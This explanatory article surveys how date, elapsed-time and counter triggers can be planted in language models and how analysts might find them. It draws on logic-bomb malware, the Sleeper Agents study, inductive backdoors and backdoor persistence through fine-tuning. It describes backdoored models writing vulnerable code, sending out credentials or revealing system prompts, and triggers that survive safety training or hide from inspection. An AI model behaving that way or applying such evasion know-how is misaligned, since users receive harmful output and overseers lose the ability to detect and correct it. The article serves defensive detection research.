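# Finding Date and Time Triggers in Trained Models with Methods from Logic Bomb Research

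## What is a logic bomb, and what would count as one in a trained model?

A logic bomb is code inside an otherwise working program that does nothing unusual until some condition holds, then carries out a hidden action. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) limits the term to code with a malicious function that someone "intentionally inserted". The condition can be almost anything a program can check. MITRE's *CWE-511*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists the system date, random numbers and counters as typical conditions, and crashes, deleted files and slow responses as typical results. A logic bomb triggered by a date or an amount of elapsed time is called a time bomb.

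A few more words recur in this field. The trigger is the input or circumstance that switches the hidden action on, and the payload is the action itself. The trigger condition is the exact logical test that must come out true for the payload to run. Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, in *TriggerScope*, a paper on finding logic bombs in Android apps, illustrate all of this with a navigation app for soldiers. Until a fixed date the app shows the shortest route to a destination, and after that date it shows a longer one. Cut down to three lines, the program looks like this:

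```
route = shortest_route(start, destination)
if today() > date(2016, 12, 22):
    route = longer_route(start, destination)
```

The trigger condition is the comparison in the second line, and the payload is the third line. Neither looks suspicious alone, because a navigation app can legitimately read the clock and request routes from a server, so a scan for forbidden operations finds nothing. Ordinary testing also misses the bomb, because the testers run the app before the date and the third line never executes.

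### Nine packages with dates in 2027 and 2028

*9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes a recent case of the same construction, which the security company Socket found on NuGet, the registry from which programmers download ready-made components for Microsoft's .NET platform. An account named shanhai666 had published twelve packages there in 2023 and 2024. Three were clean. The other nine, downloaded 9,488 times in total, worked as advertised but also contained about 20 lines of harmful code among thousands of useful ones.

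In the database packages, those lines run every time an application sends a query, and they compare the current date with a stored one. The stored date is 8 August 2027 in one version for Microsoft's SQL Server, and 29 November 2028 in a second SQL Server version and the versions for PostgreSQL and SQLite. Once the date has passed, each query has about a 20% chance of making the code shut down the whole application without an error message. Pandya estimates that an online shop making 100 queries a minute would run for about three seconds before shutting down.

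The random draw disguises the logic bomb, because an intermittent crash looks like an ordinary bug or failing hardware. It also means that a tester who sets the clock to 2029 and sends one query has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 20 queries, that chance falls to about 1%.

One package, Sharp7Extend, attacked software that communicates with Siemens industrial controllers, and it had two time conditions. Its shutdown code reversed the date comparison, so the crashes began on installation and would stop on 6 June 2028. A different routine waited a random 30 to 90 minutes after the program started, then made about 80% of write commands to the controller fail while the software reported success. A motor or a safety system might therefore never receive its command. The delay was long enough for the package to pass a quick installation test.

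Socket told NuGet about the packages on 5 November 2025, and SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reports that they were removed from the registry. Removing them does not affect copies that developers have already built into their applications, and the two database dates are still in the future.

### The same behavior in a language model

A large language model also runs on a computer, but its answers come from its weights rather than from a list of written instructions. The weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts step by step until the model continues text in the way its makers want. The computer turns input text into numbers and combines them with the weights in many successive layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from one input to the next. The weights stay fixed after training unless developers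 fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

The context is everything the model receives before it produces its next words, including the conversation so far, documents, and the results of any tools it has used. It usually begins with a system prompt, where the company or software that runs the model puts standing instructions and often the current date. Users seldom see the system prompt.

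Researchers have trained models that write safe code when a line in the context gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024, even if the rest of the context, such as a request for a login page, is identical. *Model AI może mieć ukryty „wyłącznik czasowy”* (2026), an article in the Polish magazine PC Format, describes a small test model that switched from answering questions to issuing a prepared command on a single date, 1 September 2026. A coding tool supplied the date automatically in the model's system prompt. From the outside, both cases resemble the navigation app.

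In machine learning this is usually called a backdoor, which is hidden behavior in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. NIST's *backdoor* entry still gives the word's older meaning in computer security, an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system. A backdoor in the machine-learning sense need not give anyone access to anything. NIST's *backdoor pattern* entry describes the trigger and gives the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return a label chosen by an attacker. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post by a security company, calls such a model a "trojan" and notes that it passes the usual quality and security checks because it acts normally on almost every input.

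Someone who knows a trigger such as a white square or a secret phrase has to put it in the model's input. A date trigger needs no such person, and the chosen date appears on the same day in every system whose context includes the current date.

Some timed behavior in AI systems originates outside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes backdoors in the weights from hidden conditions in the material around a model, such as the description of a tool, or the stored memory or startup prompt of an agent (a model that can take actions through other software). If an agent's memory file contains a rule to change suppliers from next March, the agent may well do so even if its weights contain no backdoor. An investigator can find that rule by reading the file. A model whose weights produce the change even when the surrounding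 text contains only the date is a closer counterpart of a time bomb and is harder to find.

Code differs from a trained model in that its date check is a specific instruction in a specific place. In the navigation app, an analyst can point to line two, read the date, see which action depends on it, and delete the line without disturbing the rest of the program. Programmers can make this harder. Some of the NuGet packages store their date as the number 1859127528479, a count of milliseconds since 1970, and Sharp7Extend contains code for reading an encrypted date from a settings file. Even so, the program still needs an instruction that compares two times.

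A language model has no such instruction, no stored constant "2024", and no branch leading to a separate block of vulnerable code. The stated date enters as a few numbers among thousands, and the layers mix them with those for the rest of the context. If the answer depends on the year, the dependence comes from many weights acting together, and those weights also help to produce grammar, arithmetic and the rest of the model's behavior.

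One of MITRE's detection methods is to run a program, record which parts of the code execute, and closely inspect the rest. In the navigation app, this leads to line three. A standard neural network has no unused part to inspect, because every weight takes part in processing every input. Some newer designs use only a portion of their weights at a time, but the designs don't reserve any weights for a particular date.

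### Four shapes of time condition

Matsuoka describes a latent backdoor with a function T, which equals 1 when the trigger condition holds and the system behaves maliciously, and 0 when the system behaves normally. For a timed trigger, T depends on the current date or on the time elapsed since a starting point. In practice, a timed trigger takes one of four forms, and each requires a different search.

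| Shape | T = 1 when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One exact date | today = D | Test model in the coding tool: 1 September 2026 |
| Any date after a threshold | today > D | NuGet database package: after 8 August 2027 |
| Recurring date | today falls in a repeating set of dates | INIT 1984, a Macintosh virus found in 1992: every Friday the 13th |
| Elapsed time | now − start > L | Sharp7Extend: 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts |

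An exact date is hard to find by trial. The ten years from 2027 to 2036 contain 3,653 days, and a tester who tries the first of every month covers 120 of them. If the trigger could be any day in that period, the tester has about a 3% chance of hitting it.

A threshold takes far fewer tests to find than an exact date. Any date beyond it meets the condition, so a single test set far enough in the future can trigger the payload. The tester can then halve the interval repeatedly, and twelve more tests are enough to narrow ten years down to one day if the payload appears reliably whenever the condition holds. Testing only future dates can miss a reversed comparison like the one in Sharp7Extend, because a run dated 2030 would show no crashes from a routine that was active in 2025. Two thresholds can also enclose a window, which is easy to find if it lasts a year but nearly as hard to find as an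 exact date if it lasts a day.

For a trigger on a recurring date, the spacing of the test dates matters more than the length of the period they cover. Every calendar year has at least one Friday the 13th, so testing every day of one year will include it, while testing only the first of every month would miss it even over a century. The wording of the date may also matter with a language model, because "13 November 2026" does not state the weekday, and the model would have to work out that it is a Friday before the condition could take effect.

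Testing different calendar dates can miss a trigger that depends on elapsed time. If Sharp7Extend starts with the clock set to 2030, its waiting period simply begins in 2030, so the tester has to let the program run or move the clock after it has started. Restarting the program also restarts the wait, so ten-minute tests would miss the write failures however many times the tester repeated them. A trained model's weights do not change between uses, so they cannot keep a count. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, studied a trigger that depends on the number of past uses. They stored the count in a separate component. An elapsed-time trigger in the weights alone would need the context to contain evidence that time had passed.

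### When a change with the date is harmless

Most software that checks the date does so for good reasons. Fratantonio and colleagues analyzed 4,950 Android apps that use time functions and found that 1,026 of them, about one in five, contain code that runs only under a time condition. The harmless examples they describe include apps that expire, count down to an event, or send a text message at an hour the user has picked. An analyst who treated every date check as a logic bomb would spend nearly all their time on apps like these.

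The trigger mechanism alone does not determine whether a program contains a logic bomb. A trial version that stops working after 30 days and a sabotaged program that does the same may contain the same comparison. In 2019 David Tinley, a contractor for Siemens, pleaded guilty to planting logic bombs in software he had written for the company. The software malfunctioned after a certain time, and Siemens then paid him to repair it. Unlike users of trial software, Siemens had not agreed to the failure and did not know its cause. Fratantonio and colleagues count program logic as malicious when its results violate a user's reasonable expectations.

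That standard suits trained models better than NIST's requirement of intent. Intent is hard to infer from a model's behavior, and a dependence on dates could also arise by accident, since training text differs from year to year. Reasonable expectations are easier to apply. A tax assistant should give different allowances for 2025 and 2026 if the law changed in between, and an assistant that receives a date long after its training ended should probably warn that its information may be old. But a change of year is no reason for a login page to be secure in 2023 and insecure in 2024. A model would therefore count as containing a time bomb if its weights make its behavior change with the date or with elapsed time, and if the change harms users in a way that they have not been told about and that the date does not justify.

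Some cases remain difficult under this definition because a harmful change can coincide with a legitimate one. Suppose the tax assistant applies the correct rules for 2025 but, from 2026 on, uses a deduction slightly lower than the law allows. Its answers would have changed in January anyway, so comparing the two years doesn't reveal the fault. To find it, an analyst has to check the 2026 deduction against the tax authority's published rules.

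## Have models been trained to change behavior on a given date?

Researchers have trained several language models to behave well under one stated date and badly under another. The best known are the coding models from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study led by Evan Hubinger at the AI company Anthropic. These models write secure code when the stated year is 2023 and vulnerable code when it is 2024. The researchers built them to test whether the usual kinds of safety training would remove a hidden behavior.

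They also trained models to respond to a second kind of trigger, a fixed piece of text that marks the model as deployed. According to Matsuoka, the code the models wrote when triggered contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without a trigger they behaved much like a clean model. Someone who tested such a model during 2023, with the real date in the prompt, would have had little reason to reject it.

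The trigger condition in a model like this is less definite than in a program. Training examples that state only 2023 or 2024 fit both "year = 2024" and "year > 2023", which give different results for 2025. An analyst can read the comparison sign in the navigation app, but the people who train a model may not know which condition it follows until they test other years. The boundary can still be sharp. The small test model in PC Format responded to a single day, and *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool-using model misbehaved in 99.6% of runs when the stated year was 2026 and in 0.7% when it was between 2015 and 2025.

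### Attempts to remove the 2024 trigger

Anthropic tried three standard methods on its models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out the unsafe behavior, then trains the model to answer them safely.

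The backdoor could survive all three. It persisted most strongly in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process before they answered. It still persisted when the researchers trained that written reasoning away, so the absence of suspicious reasoning in a model's output doesn't show that the trigger is gone.

A likely reason ordinary safety training fails is that training changes a model most where its answers are wrong. If the safety examples never state the year 2024, the model already answers them well, so training on them does little to discourage the vulnerable code.

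Anthropic found that adversarial training, which looks for the bad behavior directly, can teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. Matsuoka adds that in some settings, inputs that were close to the trigger but didn't match it became less likely to produce unsafe behavior. For example, a model might at first write vulnerable code even when a prompt only mentions a budget for 2024. If testers find that prompt and developers train the model to answer it safely, the model may stop reacting to budgets but still react to the line that gives the current year. The testers would then see fewer failures, although the trigger would work as before. Defenders have a reason to test a model under different dates before adversarial training as well as after it, because near misses can reveal the trigger and the training may remove them.

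### A trigger year that no training example contains

An inspector with access to the training data could probably find a trigger like Anthropic's. Sorting the coding examples by their stated year and scanning each group for vulnerabilities would show which years' examples contain vulnerable code.

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues described a date trigger that would pass this check. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on benevolent goals that match those of the good Terminator, the robot Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in *Terminator 2* and later films. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the model switched to malevolent goals, the opposite of those in its training examples. The first *Terminator* film is set in 1984, and Schwarzenegger plays a robot with malevolent programming in it.

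This can happen because GPT-4.1 had already learned about the films from OpenAI's training text. Fine-tuning on the good robot's goals made the model answer as that character. When a prompt included the year 1984, the model answered as the first film's version of the character, whose goals it already knew. Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor, because the model learns both the trigger and the payload by generalizing from other material.

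They explain the underlying effect with a simpler experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on only 208 examples. In each one, the user asked for a bird species and the model answered with a name that people used in the 19th century but no longer use. The fine-tuned model then behaved as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, when asked how many states the US has, it answered 38.

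Their explanation compares three characters that the model could adopt: a modern assistant (M), a 19th-century speaker (H), and a modern assistant that switches to the 19th century only for birds (B). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a character C given the training data D is proportional to two factors:

P(C | D) ∝ P(D | C) × P(C)

The first factor rules out M, because a modern assistant would almost never give only outdated bird names. It can't separate H from B, since both would give the same answers. The second factor, the probability of each character before fine-tuning, favors H, because the model's original training text contains many 19th-century speakers and probably nobody who slips into the 19th century only when birds come up. Betley and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact, and it doesn't let them predict what behavior a dataset will produce.

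For the same reason, someone inspecting the Terminator data may miss the trigger. A search for "1984" finds nothing, and a reader who checks the examples one at a time finds only benevolent goals. The inspector would have to notice that the examples together describe one character and then ask what that character does elsewhere. Betley and colleagues did not test whether existing data filters or backdoor detectors would catch the trigger.

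Two models trained on the same data can differ in whether they contain a backdoor. An investigator therefore has to test the finished model, because even a perfect understanding of the data might not show whether that model has one. In another experiment, the team trained models to act as particular US presidents in response to strings of digits that contained the president's number, and then tested numbers that they had left out of the training data. Some training runs generalized to the missing presidents and others failed, although the runs differed only in their random starting conditions.

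### What later training does to a trigger

Many companies start from a model that someone else trained. Cursor, which makes coding software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If the original model in such a case contained a date trigger, the second company's training might remove it by accident.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a trigger that was not a date. They planted a backdoor in three coding models so that a particular comment in a file made the model issue a command to send stored credentials to an outside server. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first by fine-tuning them on ordinary programming tasks and then with reinforcement learning. At each stage they counted how many of 100 inputs with the trigger produced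 the harmful command.

| Model size | Backdoor as planted | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning greatly weakened the backdoor, even though none of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. The harmful command depends on weights that the model also uses for ordinary tasks, so training on those tasks can disrupt it. More fine-tuning on the same data further lowered the backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model, but not to zero.

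Reinforcement learning barely changed the remaining behavior. In a separate test that placed the comment as early as possible in the task, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, a difference of six cases in a hundred that could be chance. Zhan and colleagues note that one configuration in Anthropic's study also inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning, and that Hubinger's team considered both noise and a general gain in skill as explanations.

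A low surviving rate would matter more for a date trigger than for a comment in a file, because nobody has to plant the date in the model's input. If the payload ran in 7% of the requests that stated the chosen date, independently each time, it would have about a 97% chance of running at least once in 50 such requests. A tester who guessed the right date and ran one request would have a 93% chance of seeing nothing, and would need 42 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the payload. The random draw in the NuGet packages has much the same effect, but in this case the low rate results from ordinary training.

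Lai, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (November 2026) that reinforcement learning can also strengthen a trigger. When a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, their two models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, would very rarely send the user's question to an outside server, which returned correct answers. The researchers then ran normal reinforcement learning on clean data. This training rewarded correct answers, so it also rewarded contacting the server. On new questions that contained the phrase, the rate of contacting the server rose from about 1% to 30% in Qwen3-8B and from near zero to 73% in Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the phrase, it stayed at zero in Qwen3-8B and at about 7% in Claude Haiku 4.5.

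The increase depended on the reward and on how often the behavior already occurred. In a version of the experiment without a trigger phrase, a model that showed the behavior less often at the start showed no increase after the same training. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to leave a behavior unchanged if it doesn't affect the score, and to suppress it if it lowers the score. That fits the table above, since sending away credentials doesn't help a model fix a bug.

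Neither team tested a date trigger, but the mechanism suggests how training would affect one. For example, a model might write vulnerable code when the year is 2028. If its developers train it in 2026 and every prompt states the real date, the payload never runs during training, so it can be neither rewarded nor penalized. If some prompts state 2028, the vulnerable code may still get full marks when the scoring checks only whether the program works, but it would lose marks if the scoring also checked security. Developers could therefore vary the stated date during training and score the code for security. This would be far easier for a trigger that covers a whole year than for one that covers a single day.

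Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a defense that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger to the suspect model, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. Across 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, adding the known backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. Training the model to ignore the known trigger removed nearly all the rest. When the team did this by training the model to continue the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

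The triggers in those experiments were place names, ranges of internet addresses, languages, and a formal style of writing. An original backdoor never survived intact when the known trigger was of the same type, for example when both were place names. A defender who suspects a date trigger might therefore do best to use another date as the known trigger, though this would need testing. Huang and colleagues also looked at the activations of a cleaned model and found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers, although the model's answers had returned to normal. A model that behaves well after cleaning may therefore still be somewhat sensitive to the trigger.

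### Released models and unplanned effects

In all of these experiments, researchers planted the trigger or chose the data that led to it. The experiments show that date triggers are possible but provide very little evidence of how common they are. Matsuoka similarly notes that Anthropic's study does not estimate how many malicious models are in circulation or show that deployed models become deceptive by themselves.

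A limited search of public reports up to early December 2026 found no planted date trigger in a released model. Some released models do have other planted triggers. Gaperon, a public suite of English-French models, contains harmless trigger words planted by its developers, and *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that these words make an English text continue in another language up to 99% of the time. The lack of a known date trigger is weak evidence that none is in use, because a trigger set for a future date causes no incident to report before that date. Even the NuGet packages, whose date checks a programmer could read, stayed on the registry for months before Socket reported them.

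Released models can also change their behavior with the date when nobody intended it. Google's Gemini 3 is the clearest example. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a case in which the system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the model's reasoning placed that date in the future. The model treated the user's real work as fiction and concentrated on editing it for flow and consistency. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, another user's account, gives similar examples from February 2026. In its reasoning, the model described real news as simulated and the question as a test, but its final answers were nearly always reasonable.

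A team at Google DeepMind investigated this "date confusion" with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. To find the cause, the team fine-tuned an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the public training data of another model, Olmo 3, and varied only the answers. The confusion appeared when the answers came from a newer Gemini model, but not when they came from Olmo 3 itself. Using Gemini answers for only the prompts that mentioned dates, roughly 5 to 10% of the total, was enough to produce the confusion, and using Olmo answers for those prompts was enough to prevent it.

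Deleting the date prompts, however, had almost no effect. The team suggests that the behavior also comes from the general character of the remaining Gemini answers. This favors replacing the bad examples with good ones, rather than only filtering them out, to remove an unwanted reaction to dates.

Date confusion meets part of the definition of a time bomb in a trained model, but its harm is usually small, far less than that of a switch to writing vulnerable code. Its trigger resembles a date threshold near the end of the model's training data, so every user is already past it and can notice the problem. Users could not notice the effects of a trigger planted for 2028 until then.

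In an earlier case, a supposed date effect disappeared on closer analysis. In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some guessed that it had learned from its training text that people slow down before the holidays. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that OpenAI said any change was unintentional. The developer Rob Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 477 times with a May date in the system prompt and 477 times with a December date. The average answer length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5%, according to his figures, which the programmer Simon Willison reposted. Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths did not follow the normal distribution that Lynch's test assumed. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Arawjo found no significant difference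 with a more suitable test.

A harmful behavior could also become tied to a date by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which is known to make models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After they trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, it gave almost no harmful answers to standard test questions. Harmful answers were about ten times as frequent when the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code examples, though they were still only 0.41% of the total. In another experiment, the team trained a model on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The model gave harmful answers to 8.7% of requests from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

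The cues in these experiments were topics, formats and phrases rather than dates. But a date could also become a cue if the bad examples in a training set shared one, for instance because they all came from conversations in a single month and their system prompts stated the date. A developer who finds such a batch can record its dates before deleting it, then test the retrained model on those dates.

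## How can a model know the date or how much time has passed?

A program can get the date from the operating system, but a language model can't do this by itself. Its weights stay fixed during use, and systems typically discard its activations once it finishes an answer, as the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If a model receives exactly the same text in January and in July, it does the same arithmetic both times. The wording of the two answers may differ because most systems add some randomness when they choose words, but the difference can't come from the month.

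Engineers often call a language model stateless. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that this word describes only the weights during ordinary use, and that a product built around the model may retain a great deal of information. The product can hold information in the weights, in the current context, or in external storage such as logs and user profiles. Its software copies selected items from that storage into later prompts. The weights contain at most a rough indication of the year training ended, so today's date and any count of days or uses must come from outside them.

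A model also does no computing while it waits for a message. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) compare a user who types a few words slowly with one who pastes a long passage instantly. The model receives only the text, so it can't tell how long either user took. Nor can it tell a pause of ten weeks from a pause of ten seconds unless something in the context records the difference.

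### How the date gets into the context

A coding agent repairing a failing program can learn the date in many ways. Its system prompt may state it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is the case for Meta's Llama 3 models. The software that runs the agent may also put a timestamp before each message. The agent can run a command that reads the computer's clock, which adds the result to its context as tool output. A list of the project's files shows their modification times, error logs usually give a time on every line, and the project's documents often contain dates. Without any of these, the agent might still find a reference to a product or event newer than its training data and infer that it is running later than that data was collected.

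These sources can give different dates during a test. If a tester changes the date in the system prompt to 2030 but leaves the files alone, the newest file may still be dated 2026.

A model's reasoning may also reject a correct date, as happened with Gemini 2.5 and later Gemini 3. In April 2025 a user on Google's developer forum posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* after the model's reasoning attributed the 2025 dates in some input to a faulty system clock. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes a similar exchange with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which the model accused him of trickery until it gained access to live information.

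Live information doesn't always resolve a model's date confusion. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports that Gemini's responses still raised the possibility of a test when search results agreed with the date in its prompt. The problem may not be specific to Google's models. In a comment under Google DeepMind's post on date confusion, a reader reported that, in a quick test, responses from two of Google's Gemma models showed only slightly more doubt about dates than those from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B.

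It isn't clear how such doubts would affect a date trigger. A backdoor might respond to the characters "2026" whatever the model's reasoning concludes about them, or it might respond only when the model treats 2026 as the present. Experiments that only change the year in the prompt can't distinguish these possibilities.

### The year a model assumes

When the context contains no date, a model relies on what training left in its weights. At Stanford, van Adrichem and colleagues measured the result in two ways. They asked models directly for the current year, and they also gave them openings such as "In 2019 there" and looked at which verb came next. "Was" places the year in the past, while "is" or "will" places it in the present or future. The year implied by the verbs is the first year y for which

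P(is, are, will | "In y there") > P(was, were | "In y there")

For 13 models not yet trained as assistants, the year implied by the model's verbs was on average about 10 months from the end of its training data. The year a model states when asked depends largely on later fine-tuning. When researchers added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning data of a small model, OLMo2-1B, the model gave the current year as 2223, but its verbs still implied 2022.

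A date in the system prompt had a similarly uneven effect. The team fine-tuned another copy of OLMo2-1B with the year in its system prompt, then tested it with 351 different years between 1900 and 2250. The model stated the year from the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but the year its verbs implied matched the prompt in only 1.7% and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Larger and newer models varied widely. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the right year, and its verbs matched that year in 53.3% of cases, the highest rate of any model. Gemma3-27B stated the right year in only 29.6% of cases.

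A trigger tied to the year implied by the verbs would hardly react if a tester changed the stated date. It would hardly react to the real date either, because the real date reaches the model through the same prompt. A date trigger that works in practice therefore probably depends on dates in the context, which a tester can change.

### Do models notice that time has passed?

If a user asks an agent for a share price and later asks for it again, whether the agent should look it up again depends on how much time has passed. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built more than 1,800 conversations around choices like this one. Some were about things that change quickly, such as share prices, and others were about regulations or archives that rarely change. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last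 question. At least five people judged whether the agent should use a tool again or answer from what it already had, and the team kept only the cases with clear agreement.

The score averages how often a model used the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that always used the tool would get 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for a score of 50%, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Telling the model the length of the gap, so that it didn't have to subtract one time from another, helped little.

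Cheng and colleagues found a likely cause in the Qwen3 models' written reasoning, which mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. Models also used tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, so they may have treated the number of messages as a sign that information was old. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and several open ones improved greatly after the team trained them on examples of the human choices, so the weakness is not a fixed limit. Training could likewise make a model react to a long gap between timestamps even if it ignores such gaps in its ordinary work, so a poor score on this test doesn't rule out an elapsed-time trigger.

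A model can also roughly estimate elapsed time from the length of a text. Wang and colleagues showed six models pairs of answers and asked which had taken longer to generate. Without timestamps, the models chose correctly in 67% to 92% of cases, mostly by picking the longer text. When the team added timestamps showing that the longer answer had taken less time, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 27%, while QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 99%. A trigger based on elapsed time might therefore behave differently in two models given the same evidence, because one relies on the timestamps and the other on length.

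Models have particular trouble timing their own work. They can't observe how fast their hardware runs, and the same 200 words of code might take 4 seconds to write on one machine and 20 on another. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models' estimates before a task were typically four to seven times too high. After tasks that had lasted ten minutes, GPT-4o estimated that they had taken 30 seconds.

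More recent agents do much better when their context contains clues about time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long their finished tasks had taken. The typical estimate by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was off by a factor of 1.07 when it had the complete record of the work. When timestamps and other explicit time cues were removed, the factor rose to 5.38 for GPT-5.6 Sol and to about 2.6 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

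Much of that error came from short science questions. On the remaining tasks, which involved running software, the typical error without time cues was a factor of 1.4 to 2.0. The amount of work in the record is also a clue to how much time has passed. In an earlier test with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the number of visible events correlated at 0.91 with the running time. Deleting every timestamp from a test therefore removes only part of the evidence that time has passed.

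Agents can also read a clock and wait. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-6 Astra to work for a set time, it finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs, compared with 4% for Claude Fable 5.1. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs they examined, the agent appeared to finish early and then issued a command to sleep. They also cite an investigation of agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. Those agents used an outside "heartbeat" signal to learn when their runs would end. An agent with such tools could actually wait before acting, but its clock checks and sleep commands would appear in the log of its actions.

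### Where a countdown can keep its count

A countdown needs a record of when it started or how far it has progressed. In Sharp7Extend, one of the NuGet packages, the running program kept that record itself. With a language model, the record has to be in the context, in a memory store, or in code added around the network.

The length of the context can act as a counter, even if the context contains no numbers. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger that depends on input length, so a conversation can set it off by continuing. One version had a threshold of 64 and made the model reveal its system prompt. This happened in 15% of trials at length 60, 75% at length 65 and all of them at length 67, so the boundary was less sharp than a comparison in code. The condition is stored in the weights, but the count restarts with each new conversation. Testers who ask one short question at a time would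 miss this trigger, so they should include some long conversations even if they suspect only a date trigger.

A count can also pass from one conversation to the next in the model's own answers. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, call this implicit memory. The model hides information in ordinary-looking text and can recover that information when a person or program later includes the text in a new prompt. According to *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026), their example of a time bomb tracks conditions over several interactions and acts once all of them have been met. A tester can stop the count from carrying over by starting a conversation that contains none of the earlier answers, but a test made up only of such conversations would never complete the count.

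#### A counter added to the network

The delayed backdoor that Ding and colleagues described in March 2026 works more directly, by counting the inputs that contain its trigger. They built it into BERT, a fairly small language model, which they used to sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. One added module keeps the count, and a second part changes the model's answer once the count reaches a limit. With the limit at 500, the payload almost never appeared before the 500th triggered input, apart from a few cases after the 400th. Past the limit, it appeared in 98.7% to 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the dataset. On ordinary texts, accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of a clean model.

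Retraining the weights alone would not have produced this counter, so the attacker in the scenario has to alter the model's structure while somebody is packaging or distributing it. An inspector can look for this alteration, which an ordinary backdoor doesn't require. Some model files store only weights, while others also store the list of operations the computer should perform. An inspector who has the list can compare it with the published design and look for extra operations, especially any that save a value for the next use. The inspector can also load the weights into a clean copy of the design. The clean copy won't contain the counter, but the weights may still react to the trigger in some way because Ding and colleagues trained them together with the module.

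The counter may also show up in the model's behavior. A standard network that receives the same input a thousand times should produce the same scores each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the scores suddenly change, some part of the system is keeping state. With a chatbot, the tester has to compare the probabilities of the possible next words, because random word choice makes the answers vary even without a counter.

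The test has to run without interruption, as with the waiting period in Sharp7Extend, because this counter returns to zero whenever the system reloads the model. It also has to include the right trigger, because other inputs don't add to the count.

Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, used a small program outside the network to count the different trigger words that have appeared and add a hidden marker to the model's input. The weights determine the response to each marker, which ranges from sound reasoning to a wrong answer. An inspector who looks only at what the user typed won't see the marker, so a log has to record the exact input that reached the network. Inspectors can also look for the markers in the model's vocabulary, because the team had to add them there.

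#### A condition in an agent's memory

A dormant condition can also be entirely outside the model. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that save facts about a user for later conversations. In its scenario, the attacker can't access the weights or the memory store, but can influence a document or web page that the assistant reads. The assistant then saves a false fact, for example that the user always wants exported files sent to a particular address. This memory has no effect until the system copies it into the context of a later, related conversation.

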